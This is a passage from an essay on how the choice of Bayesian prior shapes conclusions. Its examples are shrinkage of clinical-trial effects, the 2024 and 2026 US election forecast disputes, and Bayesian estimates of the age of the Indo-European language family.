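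Medicine offers far more cases. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) used 23,747 randomised trials from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews to estimate how large treatment effects usually are relative to their standard errors. Half of the trials had at most about a 13 per cent chance of a significant result, given the true effect. When a trial only just reaches significance, its estimate typically overstates the effect by a factor of about 1.7. Using their fitted distribution as a prior cuts such an estimate by a little over a third. With this many trials, uncertainty about the prior's shape is negligible, unlike with only eight schools.

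*Evaluating a shrinkage estimator for the treatment effect in clinical trials*, by van Zwet, Lu Tian and Rob Tibshirani, found that this kind of shrinkage gave smaller errors than the usual estimate across the Cochrane trials, and that its intervals contained the true effect more reliably. Van Zwet described the gain as "roughly like doubling the sample size" in *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (2023), a post on Gelman's blog. He also called it "kind of irresponsible" to ignore thousands of earlier trials.

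### Who decides which cases are alike?

This assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the analyst knows nothing that would distinguish one case from another. Data can cast doubt on this assumption, but someone has to choose the collection of cases first. Van Zwet and colleagues expected both Bayesians and frequentists to object that a new trial isn't exchangeable with tens of thousands of others. They offered their method to supplement other analyses.

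The estimate depends heavily on which collection of trials the analyst uses. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) reports a similar calculation for only 178 results, all from placebo-controlled phase 3 trials. Phase 3 trials are large, late trials that usually test treatments that did well in earlier ones. Suppose a new phase 3 trial estimates that a drug prevents 10 heart attacks per 1,000 patients, a result that is just significant. Pooling it with all the Cochrane trials lowers the estimate to about 6.3, while pooling it with only the phase 3 trials lowers it to about 8.7. The phase 3 group is more like the new trial, but it contains less than one per cent as many results.

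Commenters on the 2023 post argued about who should get to make this choice. They discussed a trial in which the estimated rate of harm was 25 per cent lower in the treatment group, which shrinkage reduced to 16 per cent. One commenter, Henry, objected that shrinkage pulls the estimate of a researcher with a new theory towards the results of the people whose theory she is challenging, even if her study is better than theirs. Van Zwet replied that she could include the study's quality as prior information, but that others might not be convinced and might reasonably prefer to treat her study like any other. Another commenter added that every researcher would claim to be an exception, including those whose trials are already in the database, and that even a close look at the details might not settle who is right. Van Zwet's position seems the better starting point, because many studies whose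 designers think them exceptional look better than they should because of luck, but it gives established views an advantage.

Some newer methods let the data limit the pooling. *Beyond Exchangeability* (2026) proposes a way to add outside patients to a trial's comparison group. The final estimate is a weighted average of one that uses only the trial and one that also uses the outside patients, and the weight on the second should fall towards zero if the outside patients bias the result. This safeguard is useful, but detecting the bias takes data, and people pool because they have little. Comparable cases can also be hard to assemble. In *Using Prior Studies to Design Experiments* (2026), the main practical difficulty in building a prior from past cancer trials was that the trials measured different things and divided patients into subgroups differently.

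Pooling has more obvious political consequences when the cases are places or groups of people. Efron and Morris also pooled infection rates for toxoplasmosis, a disease caused by a parasite, from 36 cities in El Salvador. One city had 29 per cent more infections than expected from its residents' ages, the highest figure of all, but with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Pooling cut its excess to 3.5 per cent and moved it from first place to twelfth. If a health ministry sent doctors to the ten worst cities, this city would get them without pooling but not with it. Without pooling, though, the ministry would often be responding to chance, because the cities with the highest and lowest measured rates had the two largest standard errors.

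Grouping the cities by region or income would have pulled each city's estimate towards a different average. In Rubin's data, if schools A, G and H were in a rich district and the other five in a poor one, the rich district's average gain would be 19.5 points and the poor district's 2.9. Pooling each district separately, with τ still at 5, would change school A's estimate from 9.7 to 20.3 and school C's from 6.7 to 2.3. This split exaggerates the effect of grouping because it was chosen to fit the results, and an analyst who did the same would mostly be fitting noise. But an analyst who chose the districts beforehand would still be assuming that a district's income matters more to coaching gains than, say, the size of its classes.

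People can reasonably object to either grouping. If coaching works less well in poor districts, separate averages will make the estimates more accurate overall. They will also lower the estimate for an excellent programme in a poor district because other programmes in poor districts did worse. A single average avoids that, but it makes poor schools' programmes look more effective than they are, which could hide a need for something better. Not pooling is also a choice of prior, because it amounts to assuming that τ is infinite, which is absurd for a test with a 600-point range.

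An AI system asked whether sanctions will shorten a particular war also has to pool evidence from other wars, because one war provides little evidence on its own. It might group that war with other civil wars or with other wars in the same region, and the two groupings could give different averages. Nobody can currently check which wars a language model treated as similar.

In medicine, the groups are sometimes ethnic. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) recommends pooling subgroups of patients more routinely, arguing that this usually gives more realistic estimates than treating each subgroup separately or giving all of them the overall result. It also discusses the regularised horseshoe, a prior that shrinks small differences strongly but allows a few large ones to remain.

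Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in most patients, and a trial measures no change in a small ethnic minority, with a standard error of 6. If τ is 3, the pooled estimate for the minority is 8 points, and doctors will prescribe the drug. If the drug does nothing for these patients, they will take it for no benefit. If τ is 12, the estimate is 2 points, and doctors may not prescribe it. But even if the drug works just as well for the minority, a trial this small would fail to find a significant benefit about 60 per cent of the time. An analyst might set τ at 12 because she thinks useless treatment is the worse error, or at 3 because she thinks it worse to deny people a treatment that works. Either way, the prior would already reflect her values when the doctor weighed the same harms.

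## Election forecasts that combine polls with economic and political conditions

Election forecasters also build a prior from a few earlier cases. Polls predict the result of a US presidential election poorly months in advance, so many forecasters begin with the "fundamentals": economic growth, the president's approval rating, and whether the president is running again. Political scientists have long used these to predict the incumbent party's share of the vote. Forecasters then update this prior with polls.

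### Fitting a prior to 18 elections

To build such a prior, a forecaster records growth, approval and incumbency for each past election and finds the weights on those factors that would best have predicted the results. The Economist's 2020 model used an index of economic growth that combined eight variables and went back to 1940 (Morris 2020, lecture, *Innovations in poll aggregation and election forecasting*). It also drew on each state's previous results (Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris 2020, *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*).

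The United States held 18 presidential elections between the Second World War and 2020. Fitting a formula with three factors and a constant to them leaves little information about how large the formula's errors tend to be. If it missed the past results by about 2 percentage points of the vote, after allowing for the fitting, then by the usual calculation its true typical error could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 3.2 points. Even that range holds only if nobody picked the factors because they happened to fit.

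The size of this error determines how much the prior counts. If polls and fundamentals are independent and each has a bell-shaped error, Bayes' rule weights each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard error σ:

combined estimate = (polls/σₚ² + fundamentals/σ_f²) / (1/σₚ² + 1/σ_f²)

The combined standard error is one over the square root of the total precision. Suppose polls put a candidate at 48 per cent of the two-party vote, give or take 2 points, and the fundamentals put her at 51.

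| Error assumed for the fundamentals | Weight on polls | Combined estimate | Chance of a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals ignored | 100% | 48.0 ± 2.0 | 16% |
| ± 3 | 69% | 48.9 ± 1.7 | 26% |
| ± 1.5 | 36% | 49.9 ± 1.2 | 47% |

Both 1.5 and 3 are compatible with the 18 elections, so the forecaster can't tell from them whether this candidate is a clear underdog or nearly level.

Polls gain weight as the election approaches. In Linzer (2013), *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States*, the forecasts begin about as accurate as the historical model and improve as more polls arrive. The Economist's model, which built on Linzer's, uses economic and political conditions to set the prior for opinion on election day, then works backwards to the latest polls. It treats opinion as a random walk, in which each day's support equals the previous day's plus a small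 random change.

If support typically moves 0.2 points a day, it will move about 2 points in 100 days and about 1 point in 25 days, because random changes partly cancel. If polls had no other errors, the ± 2 in the table would therefore be right for late July, and ± 1 for mid-October. If the candidate were still polling at 48 in mid-October, her chance with the looser prior would be 4 per cent instead of 26.

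A forecaster who thinks opinion moves only 0.1 points a day would reach that 4 per cent in July. The assumed daily movement is therefore a second prior, and it can matter as much as the first. Heidemanns and colleagues say that their model is sensitive to its priors, its choice of predictors and its assumptions about which states move together. They adjusted these choices partly by checking whether the forecasts looked reasonable.

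### Biden's chances in July 2024

A public dispute arose in 2024 over how much weight to give the fundamentals. Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site 538, kept the rights to his model when he left and now publishes it in his newsletter, Silver Bulletin. ABC News, which owned 538, hired G. Elliott Morris from the Economist to build a replacement.

Morris's model launched in June and showed a toss-up between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Silver launched his on 26 June with odds that favoured Trump, under the headline *The presidential election isn't a toss-up* (Silver, 2024). The next day Biden did badly in a televised debate. By 18 July the polls had moved about 2 points towards Trump, but 538 had raised Biden's chance of winning to 53 per cent, compared with 28 per cent in Silver's model.

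Silver Bulletin's *Why I don't buy 538's new election model* compared the national figures.

| National popular vote, 18 July 2024 | Silver | 538 |
|---|---|---|
| Polls | Trump +2.0 | Trump +1.9 |
| Fundamentals | Biden +2.5 | Biden +3.3 |
| Weight on polls | about 70% | about 15% (Silver's estimate) |
| Forecast | Trump +0.6 | Biden +2.6 |

Silver's and 538's forecasts used similar inputs, and most of the gap between them comes from the weights. Applying 538's weights to Silver's inputs would have put Biden ahead by 1.8 points, and applying Silver's weights to 538's inputs would have put Trump ahead by 0.3.

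Silver argued that 538 treated the fundamentals as a strong prior, and that forecasters should be wary of strong priors because they have only one election every four years to learn from. He said models based on fundamentals alone had done little better than guessing on new elections and couldn't account for Biden's age. He also thought 538 overestimated how far the polls might still move, because it based its estimate on polls going back to 1948, and voters used to change their minds more readily. 538's forecast gave Biden a 14 per cent chance of winning the popular vote by ten points or more, while Silver's gave him 1.4 per cent.

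Silver also found the model inconsistent. Its published margin of error was wider for the fundamentals than for the polls, yet it appeared to rely mostly on the fundamentals. In Wisconsin, the polls had Trump ahead by 2.7 points and the fundamentals had Biden ahead by 0.2, but the combined forecast had Biden ahead by 1.3. Silver acknowledged that he sold a competing product and disliked Morris.

The case for 538's approach was that polls have little predictive value until roughly 75 days before an election. Semafor's *The only place Biden is winning* quoted a source at ABC News who said that 538 gave more weight to incumbency than other models did and was suspicious of state polls. Both positions were defensible in July. In 1988 the Democrat Michael Dukakis led in the summer polls and lost.

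Andrew Gelman, who worked on the Economist's forecast, thought that Silver and FiveThirtyEight agreed on the statistical principles but disagreed about how much opinion could still change before November (*My comments on Nate Silver’s comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast*, Gelman, 2024). The Economist's model, like Silver's, allowed only for small swings, and it gave the Republicans a 75 per cent chance of winning.

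Gelman also noted that in August 2020, when Silver ran 538, its 95 per cent interval for Florida was 32 points wide. Four years later Silver complained that Morris's interval for Pennsylvania was too wide, at 35 points. Morris had issued narrower forecasts at the Economist than he did at 538, and Silver's became narrower after he left 538. Gelman suggested that running a prominent site may have made each man more worried about excessive certainty. If so, a concern about which mistake would be worse affected the width of the prior, and therefore Biden's forecast chance of winning.

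Ron Klain, Biden's former chief of staff, cited 538's forecast as a reason for Biden to stay in the race.

### What 538 changed

538 (2024) published an explanation in August that confirms much of Silver's criticism. On 21 July, the day Biden withdrew, polls in Pennsylvania had Trump ahead by 3.9 points and the fundamentals had Biden ahead by 1. Given the errors that 538 assumed for each, precision weighting should have put 74 per cent of the weight on the polls, for a forecast of Trump +2.6. The model's actual forecast was Trump +0.3, which implies a weight of about 27 per cent on the polls.

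According to 538, the code ran as designed, but the design unintentionally pulled the whole forecast towards the fundamentals. The model estimated how far polls would move before November in every state at once, with each state's movement tied to the others'. The pull arose because the model had very little data about that movement and used a rigid pattern of links between states taken from the fundamentals model. Tests on past elections had not revealed the problem because it was visible only when polls and fundamentals diverged. The designers had written down their priors but didn't foresee their combined effect.

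The revised model ran the two forecasts separately and took a weighted average. Polls got about 65 per cent of the weight 200 days before the election, 81 per cent at 69 days, and 98.5 per cent on election day. Morris's team conceded that this gave up some of the advantages of a single Bayesian model, but anyone could now see how much weight the fundamentals received.

Even the 98.5 per cent figure depends on a choice about how to use the fundamentals. 538 used both the polls and the fundamentals to predict what the polls would show on election day, and allowed separately for the chance that all the polls would be wrong. State polls had missed the margin by an average of 4 points in the previous two presidential elections. A forecaster who instead used the fundamentals to check the polls themselves would give the fundamentals more weight at the end.

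By election day both sites rated the race between Trump and Kamala Harris about even. Trump won, but his win couldn't settle the argument about July, because the July forecasts were about a candidate who had since left the race.

### The midterms of November 2026

Forecasters used similar methods for the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. Morris, who by then ran the site FiftyPlusOne, averaged three models, one based on polls, one on fundamentals and one on experts' race ratings. One prior came from midterm voters' tendency to turn against the president's party. FiftyPlusOne measured this shift across the seven midterms from 1998 to 2022, and from late July it added 1.7 points to the Democrats' expected margin.

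The Democrats won both chambers. Before the vote, as reported by Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, the forecasters and betting markets had given them these chances:

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket (betting market) | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi (betting market) | 94% | 75.5% |
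| The Economist | 92–93% | about 50% |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | not given |

Morris was grading his own forecast on provisional counts, and he said that small differences in method could have put any of these forecasters first. The House result does little to distinguish them. A Democratic House was 98/84, or about 1.17, times as probable under FiftyPlusOne's forecast as under Decision Desk HQ's, so someone who began with no preference between the two should now think it 54 per cent likely that FiftyPlusOne has the better model.

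The size of the victory was more informative and surprised nearly everyone. On 3 August, FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026) predicted 230 Democratic seats in the House, with a range of 211 to 253. Two days after the vote, Morris put the total at 255 to 260, including projected wins. Jeyaretnam (2026), in *The Democratic Wins No Election Forecaster Expected*, counted more than a dozen races in which no forecaster had expected a Democrat to win.

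Much of the error came from the polls. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) found that they understated the Democratic margin by 4.7 points in the national House vote and by at least 2 points in 21 of 27 races for governor and senator.

Past midterm results would have helped to correct them. *US midterms 2026* (Fisher, 2026) pointed out on the day of the vote that the Democrats had won the House in every midterm under a Republican president since 1954 except 2002, the year after the September 11 attacks. An article from the think tank Brookings had also argued before the vote that forecasters who rated races one by one paid too little attention to the economy and the president's approval.

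But a forecaster would have drawn the opposite lesson from the previous midterm. In 2022, Biden's unpopularity and the usual midterm pattern both pointed to a Republican wave, while polls of individual races did not. As Silver Bulletin recalled in August 2026, the polls were basically right, and the Democrats lost only nine House seats. A forecaster who gave history less weight after 2022 would probably have done worse in 2026.

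### How many elections would settle it?

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long it would take to tell good forecasters from bad ones. They imagined a forecaster who picks the right winner with a fixed probability and a pundit who flips a coin, and worked out how many elections must pass before the forecaster has a 95 per cent chance of having made more correct calls.

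| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

At the time, 538 had called three of the last four elections correctly. The assumptions were generous, because forecasters' skill and elections both change. Telling two competent forecasters apart takes far longer. If the favourite truly wins 89 per cent of the time, a forecaster who always gives the favourite an 89 per cent chance would need 2,588 years to establish a better record than one who always gives 85 per cent.

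Forecasters also predict every state, which might seem to give them fifty tests at once. Grimmer and colleagues show why it doesn't. If a forecaster's errors in any two states have correlation ρ, then after *T* elections in *N* states the variance of the measured accuracy is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(*NT*) + σ²ρ/*T*

where σ² is the variance of a single call. More states shrink only the first term. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.5, one election provides about as much information as two independent results.

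To make the test more realistic, they drew thousands of years of election maps from 538's 2020 model, treated that model as the truth, and counted how many elections it took for its state-by-state Brier scores to reliably beat those of other forecasts. It took 21 elections, or 84 years, to beat the Economist's forecast, and 14 to beat 538's own outdated forecast from 2016. On predictions of the national electoral vote, scored by average error, a thousand elections weren't enough to separate the 2020 model from the Economist's.

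They also compared polls with fundamentals in the four elections from 2008 to 2020. Forecasts based on polls were closer to the result in 2008 and 2012, and the average forecast based on fundamentals was closer in 2016 and 2020. Over all four, the typical error was 0.9 percentage points of the vote for polls and 1.0 for fundamentals.

Gelman replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), where he also published other forecasters' comments. His main objection was that counting only wins and losses throws away information. Forecasters predict the margin, and no sensible forecaster would have called the 1984 landslide a coin flip. Morris similarly argued that a random guesser doesn't know that Wyoming will vote Republican, and that a fairer comparison would be with someone who assumes each state votes as it did last time. The economist Rajiv Sethi expected that anyone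 who bet in prediction markets using coin-flip probabilities would lose heavily.

Grimmer and colleagues answered that a better-informed pundit would be even harder to tell from a skilled forecaster. Gelman agreed with them that past accuracy can rule out absurd forecasts, such as the 99 per cent chance that some models gave Hillary Clinton in 2016, but can't distinguish between reasonable ones.

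One prior gave the candidate polling at 48 per cent a 26 per cent chance of winning, and the other gave her 47 per cent. If a race like hers took place every four years and one of the two forecasts were exactly right, it would take about 30 elections, on average, for wins and losses to favour the better forecast by 20 to 1. Scoring the predicted vote share would cut that to between 6 and 11 elections. Gelman is right that this is a great improvement, but it still means waiting 25 to 45 years, during which voters and pollsters would change. An AI system that answers hundreds of short-term questions can build up a record much faster, but that record would be little help in judging how far to trust the fundamentals in a presidential race.

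### Effects on voters

Forecasts may also affect how people vote. Grimmer and colleagues cite *Projecting confidence*, a 2020 paper by Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes, as evidence that forecasts lower turnout and mislead people about candidates' prospects. By the end of their paper, they say more cautiously that forecasts are "potentially depressing votes for forecasted winners". A forecaster who had given Clinton a 98 per cent chance of winning wrote for the Center for Politics in 2020 that marketing such probabilities to the general public does them a disservice.

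The choice of prior can affect the election result if supporters of the likely winner stay at home because they think the race is over. In the example, the candidate's opponent has an 84 per cent chance of winning on polls alone, 74 per cent with the looser prior and 53 per cent with the tighter one. The same polls might therefore leave his supporters feeling safe or anxious, depending on the forecast.

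This gives forecasters a reason other than accuracy to prefer cautious numbers. FiftyPlusOne says it forecasts partly to protect trust in polling, by preparing people for the errors that polls usually make. That is a respectable aim, and accurate margins of error would serve it. But a forecaster could also widen the margins beyond what the evidence supports to keep voters from becoming complacent, and readers would have no simple way to tell.

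Reporting the expected vote share first would remove some of the temptation. The three calculations put the candidate at 48.0, 48.9 and 49.9 per cent of the vote, a close race in each case. The differences look large only when the forecaster converts these shares into chances of winning, which are 16, 26 and 47 per cent.

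## Dating the Indo-European languages

Proto-Indo-European is the lost ancestor of more than 400 languages, including English, Russian, Persian and Hindi. Nobody can observe its break-up, so estimates of the date can't be checked against the event itself, as election forecasts can within days. Since 2003 researchers have used Bayesian methods to estimate the date from lists of words. Their estimates have ranged from under 6,000 to over 8,000 years ago, and much of the difference comes from their priors.

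The two leading theories imply different dates. According to the steppe hypothesis, herders spread the languages from the grasslands north of the Black and Caspian Seas, starting between 6,500 and 5,500 years ago. According to the Anatolian hypothesis, which the archaeologist Colin Renfrew proposed in 1987, early farmers spread them from what is now Turkey, starting between 9,500 and 8,000 years ago. Archaeologists care because the answer bears on how languages spread across continents and whether farming or herding did more to shape Europe. The question also has an ugly political history. The Nazis claimed the first speakers as the ancestors of a Germanic master race. In India, many Hindu nationalists reject the view that people from outside brought the language that became Sanskrit.

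### From words to dates

The method starts from a list of about 200 basic meanings, such as "feather", "fire" and "two". Researchers enter each language's ordinary word for each meaning and group the words by root. English *feather* and Greek *ftero* come from one root, Spanish *pluma* from another and Persian *par* from a third. Each root becomes a column of ones and zeros showing which languages have it.

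The researchers then need several priors. A tree prior gives a probability to every possible dated family tree before the word data are used. A clock prior describes how fast languages replace their words and how much that rate varies. Calibration priors give the ages of languages that left written records, such as Latin, or of splits that historians can date. A program then draws thousands of dated trees in proportion to their posterior probability, and the ages of their roots give the estimate of the family's age.

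The priors matter because the words alone can't separate a fast rate of change from a long time. Suppose a language replaces basic words at a rate λ per thousand years, so that after *t* thousand years it keeps a share e^(−λ*t*) of the list. Two languages that split *t* thousand years ago still share a word only if both have kept it, so they share e^(−2λ*t*). If they share 20 per cent, then

*t* = −ln 0.2 / 2λ

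If a language keeps 86 per cent of its word list over a thousand years (λ = 0.151), the split was about 5,300 years ago. If it keeps about 90 per cent (λ = 0.10), the split was about 8,000 years ago. Both combinations of rate and date predict the same 20 per cent shared vocabulary, so the likelihood ratio between the two dates is 1. A longer word list would give a more precise percentage, but it would still fix only the product of rate and time.

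In the 1950s linguists tried to get round this by assuming that every language replaces basic words at the same rate, a method called glottochronology. It fell out of favour when they found how much the rates differ. One form of Norwegian has replaced words about five times as fast as Icelandic since the two separated. Gray, Atkinson and Greenhill call glottochronology "fundamentally flawed" but argue that the newer methods can date languages reliably, because they let rates vary and estimate them from languages of known age.

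That estimate depends on how the ancient languages fit into the tree. Suppose French has kept 72 per cent of the word list from Latin of 2,150 years ago. If French descends from that Latin, the changes took 2,150 years, and λ is 0.153. If French instead descends from an unrecorded sister of Latin that split off 500 years earlier, the path between them runs 500 years back from Latin to the split and then 2,650 years forward to French. The same changes then took 3,150 years, and λ is 0.104. For the two languages that share 20 per cent, the first rate gives a split 5,300 years ago and the second gives one 7,700 years ago. These figures are invented, but Indo-European scholars have had much the same disagreement.

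### Four estimates

Russell Gray and Quentin Atkinson published the first Bayesian analysis in 2003. They used a list of words from 84 modern languages, plus Hittite and two extinct Tocharian languages from western China, and calibrated the tree with the dates of historically attested splits. They estimated that its root was between 7,800 and 9,800 years old, as the Anatolian hypothesis predicts.

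In 2012 Remco Bouckaert and colleagues analysed 103 languages, 20 of them ancient or medieval, to estimate when and where the ancestral language was spoken. After they corrected a coding error in 2013, their median estimate of its age was 7,580 years. Their tree prior gave practically no probability to a tree in which one recorded language is the ancestor of another, so Latin had to be placed as a sister of the ancestor of French.

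Chang, Cathcart and colleagues (*Ancestry-constrained phylogenetic analysis supports the Indo-European steppe hypothesis*, 2015) changed this assumption by requiring eight ancient and medieval languages, including Latin, Vedic Sanskrit and Old English, to be the ancestors of 39 modern ones. Their main analysis gave a median age for the family of 5,950 years. Removing any one of the eight requirements raised this by at most 180 years, but removing all of them, in a related set of runs, raised it by 1,200.

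*Language trees with sampled ancestors* (Heggarty et al., 2023) allowed ancient languages to be ancestors of later ones but did not require it. More than 80 specialists coded a new set of words from 161 languages, 52 of them no longer spoken. The median estimate of the family's age rose to 8,120 years.

| | Languages | Ancient languages as ancestors | Age of the root, in years (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
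| Bouckaert and colleagues, corrected | 103 | Ruled out | 7,580 (5,970–9,350) |
| Chang and colleagues | 52 | Eight required | 5,950 (4,870–7,190) |
| Heggarty and colleagues | 161 | Allowed | 8,120 (6,740–9,610) |

Priors don't account for all of these differences. When Chang and colleagues reran the analysis by Bouckaert's group, they got a root age of 7,750 years. Dropping six languages with very incomplete word lists cut that to 6,810, and adding the ancestry requirements cut it only a little further, to 6,440. One of the six was Luvian, an extinct relative of Hittite. At least 33 of its 99 words were miscoded, which made the language seem to have changed faster than it did and pushed the estimated root date back. Better data can fix such errors whatever the prior.

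### Was Latin the ancestor of French?

Historians of language would ordinarily say that the Romance languages descend from the Latin we know from writing. Chang and colleagues argue that the alternative requires an unrecorded spoken Latin whose basic vocabulary already differed a good deal from that of written Latin. They checked 13 cases in which nearly all the Romance languages had replaced the Latin word, and in each case the old word was still the ordinary one, even in colloquial sources such as Plautus's comedies. For example, the Romans said *ignis* for "fire", and *focus*, the source of French *feu*, still meant "hearth".

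They also explain why a model might wrongly infer that Latin was not the ancestor of French. Related languages often make the same change separately. Latin *homo* meant "person", but French *homme* came to mean "man", and the Irish word *duine*, from the same root, made the same shift. In the model's data, French and Irish therefore share a root for "man" that Latin lacks, which is easier to account for if French inherited the root from a sister of Latin. About 7 per cent of the roots in the modern descendants of the eight languages are of this kind, even excluding known loanwords.

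Heggarty and colleagues reply that a written language is seldom the exact ancestor of a spoken one. The Old English in their data, for example, is West Saxon, which is not the main source of modern English. They say that even one difference in basic vocabulary means that two lineages had already separated. Under their tree prior, each of 27 candidates had a 42 to 78 per cent chance of being a direct ancestor. Once the vocabulary data were included, only Classical Armenian and three forms of ancient Greek still had more than a 1 per cent chance.

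They also point out that forced ancestry gives some implausibly late dates. It has the Romance languages starting to diverge only about 1,000 years ago, although regional differences in Latin were already arising a millennium earlier. Chang and colleagues had noticed this and attributed it to neighbouring languages that kept changing in parallel after they split. To correct for it, they added the typical error for three datable splits to the age of the root, which raised the root's age to 6,480 years. That is still within the steppe range, but the correction assumes that a prehistoric split behaved like three much later ones.

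The two groups even interpret the same Latin word differently. Latin had the word *os* for "mouth", but the Romance languages use descendants of *bucca*, such as French *bouche*. Heggarty and colleagues say colloquial Latin already used *bucca* for "mouth" in the time of Cato the Elder, who died in 149 BC. Chang and colleagues say it meant "jaw" and was only sometimes used as an expressive synonym for "mouth".

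At the faster rate in the example, a language replaces about 30 of 200 basic words in a thousand years, so each replaced word represents about 33 years of separate development. If all 13 Romance replacements were already normal in spoken Latin, they would represent about 430 years, close to the 500 years that moved the split from 5,300 to 7,700 years ago. Heggarty and colleagues are probably right that written Latin wasn't the exact ancestor. But a difference of one or two words would justify only decades of separation, and a prior favouring short separations would express that better than one that requires ancestry or rules it out.

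### Changing the tree prior

*Three tree priors and five datasets* (Rama 2018) changed the tree prior while keeping the words the same. The coalescent prior comes from population genetics, where it describes how lineages within one population trace back to a common ancestor. If all the languages were modern, the last two lineages under this prior would take on average about half the tree's age to meet, so it favours a long gap between the root and the next split. The fossilised birth-death prior assumes that languages split and die out at steady rates, and allows a recorded language to be an ancestor of others. The uniform prior makes every date for a split equally likely, within the limits set by the root and by the languages below the split.

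| Median age of the root, in years | Coalescent | Birth-death | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 languages, uncorrected | 9,821 | 7,512 | 6,789 |
| 94 languages, corrected | 7,984 | 6,551 | 5,935 |
| 52 languages, corrected | 8,228 | 6,826 | 6,462 |

The coalescent prior fitted the data much worse than the other two, by 79 to 152 points on the scale that Rama used. The birth-death and uniform priors were never more than about 5 points apart, although their dates differed by 360 to 720 years. On the uncorrected data, the uniform prior gave a Bayes factor of 67 for the steppe hypothesis, while the birth-death prior gave 7 for the Anatolian one. These Bayes factors compare only the two hypotheses' date ranges and leave out the gap between 6,500 and 8,000 years ago. The birth-death medians for all five of Rama's datasets fall in that gap, so a large Bayes factor for the steppe hypothesis doesn't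 mean that the estimated date falls in the steppe range.

To calculate these Bayes factors, researchers run the program twice, once with the word data and once without. The run without data shows what the priors imply together, which may differ from what anyone intended because tree priors and calibration dates interact. Suppose that without the data, 5 per cent of the trees have a steppe date and 7 per cent an Anatolian date, and that with the data, the shares are 40 and 4 per cent. The steppe share is then 8 times its original size and the Anatolian share 0.57 times, so the Bayes factor for the steppe over Anatolia is 8/0.57, or 14. When Rama ran the coalescent prior without data, it produced no trees of steppe age for any of the five datasets, so the prior had nearly excluded the steppe hypothesis before any word data were used.

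When Heggarty and colleagues ran their model without the language data, the median age of the root was 5,815 years. Adding the words moved it back 2,305 years, to 8,120, which is good evidence that their tree prior didn't simply favour an old root. Andrew Ritchie and Simon Ho provided some independent support for the method's stability in 2019, when they tried different tree priors on four sets of language data and found the estimated ages fairly robust, though less so than in genetics.

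But the run without data can miss a subtler problem, which three of Heggarty's co-authors have since helped to expose. In a conference talk, *Model misspecification and overestimation of phylogenetic root age*, King, Hermann and colleagues (2025) analysed 417 Oceanic languages, whose early history archaeologists can date fairly well. When they capped the age of the root at 3,300 years, the words fitted exactly as well as they did with older roots, so the older dates came from something other than the fit to the words.

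This can happen when the words reveal the shape of the tree and the tree prior then favours an old root for a tree of that shape. Adding the words changes the date, even though they don't distinguish between old and young roots. King and colleagues conclude that a badly chosen tree prior could make the clock uninformative. They found the same pattern in plant DNA, and say it isn't clear how widespread it is. Their result weakens the argument from the run without data, but it doesn't show that the Indo-European date of 8,120 years is wrong. An AI system that dated languages from word lists would also need a tree prior, and a user who saw only the date and its margin of error couldn't tell how much of the date came from the words.

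Other linguistic evidence can enter as a prior on the date. Many linguists reconstruct words for wheels and wagons in Proto-Indo-European, or in the ancestor of every branch except Anatolian, which includes Hittite. People invented wheeled transport long after farming reached Europe, so early farmers couldn't have had those words. Heggarty and colleagues consider the interpretation of such reconstructions controversial. Language Log's *Computational phylogeny of Indo-European* includes a complaint that it would be "pseudo-scientific" to assume that computational results override traditional ones.

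Bayes' rule can combine the evidence from the wagon words with the evidence from the word lists. In one of the runs by Chang and colleagues without ancestry requirements, the word lists favoured the Anatolian dates by about 6 to 1. A linguist who already favoured the steppe hypothesis by 20 to 1 because of the wagon words would still favour it by about 3 to 1. Someone who gave the wagon words no weight and began at even odds would favour Anatolia. Neither would have misread the word lists. Their disagreement seems to come more from training than from politics, since linguists tend to trust reconstructed vocabulary and specialists in statistical methods tend to trust the language trees.

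### What ancient DNA adds

DNA from ancient skeletons shows that people with ancestry from the steppe moved into Europe in large numbers about 5,000 years ago, so they probably brought several branches of Indo-European with them. But Heggarty and colleagues note that steppe ancestry is less evident in Mycenaean Greece, the Balkans and Anatolia, where people also spoke Indo-European languages. They propose a hybrid theory, in which the languages began south of the Caucasus about 8,100 years ago, and one branch moved north to the steppe and later spread into Europe.

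Two papers in *Nature* in February 2025 supported a later date. Iosif Lazaridis and colleagues studied DNA from 435 individuals and identified a population between the Caucasus and the lower Volga. It contributed about four-fifths of the ancestry of the Yamnaya, herders who spread across the steppe about 5,000 years ago. It also contributed at least a tenth of the ancestry of people in central Anatolia in the Bronze Age, when the region's rulers spoke Hittite. Lazaridis and colleagues proposed that this population spoke the common ancestor of Hittite and all other Indo-European languages between about 6,400 and 6,000 years ago. The companion paper, by Alexey Nikitin and colleagues, traced how populations mixed north of the Black Sea before the Yamnaya appeared.

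These findings give the steppe hypothesis an answer to its hardest problem, which was how Hittite could have come from a population that seemed to have left no descendants in Anatolia. But they don't show that the newcomers brought the language. People who think small groups of migrants seldom replace the local language will find it more likely that the other nine-tenths of the Anatolians' ancestors already spoke an early form of Hittite. Turkish, however, spread across Anatolia although most people there kept mainly local ancestry, and people who give weight to such cases will think a tenth of the ancestry is enough for the newcomers to have brought Hittite.

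A population can adopt a new language with little change in its ancestry, or keep its language while its ancestry changes, so a more precise estimate of the Anatolians' ancestry wouldn't settle which view is right. The oldest written records of any Indo-European language are about 3,700 years old, more than two thousand years younger than the population that Lazaridis and colleagues identified.

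## Forecasting events that have never happened

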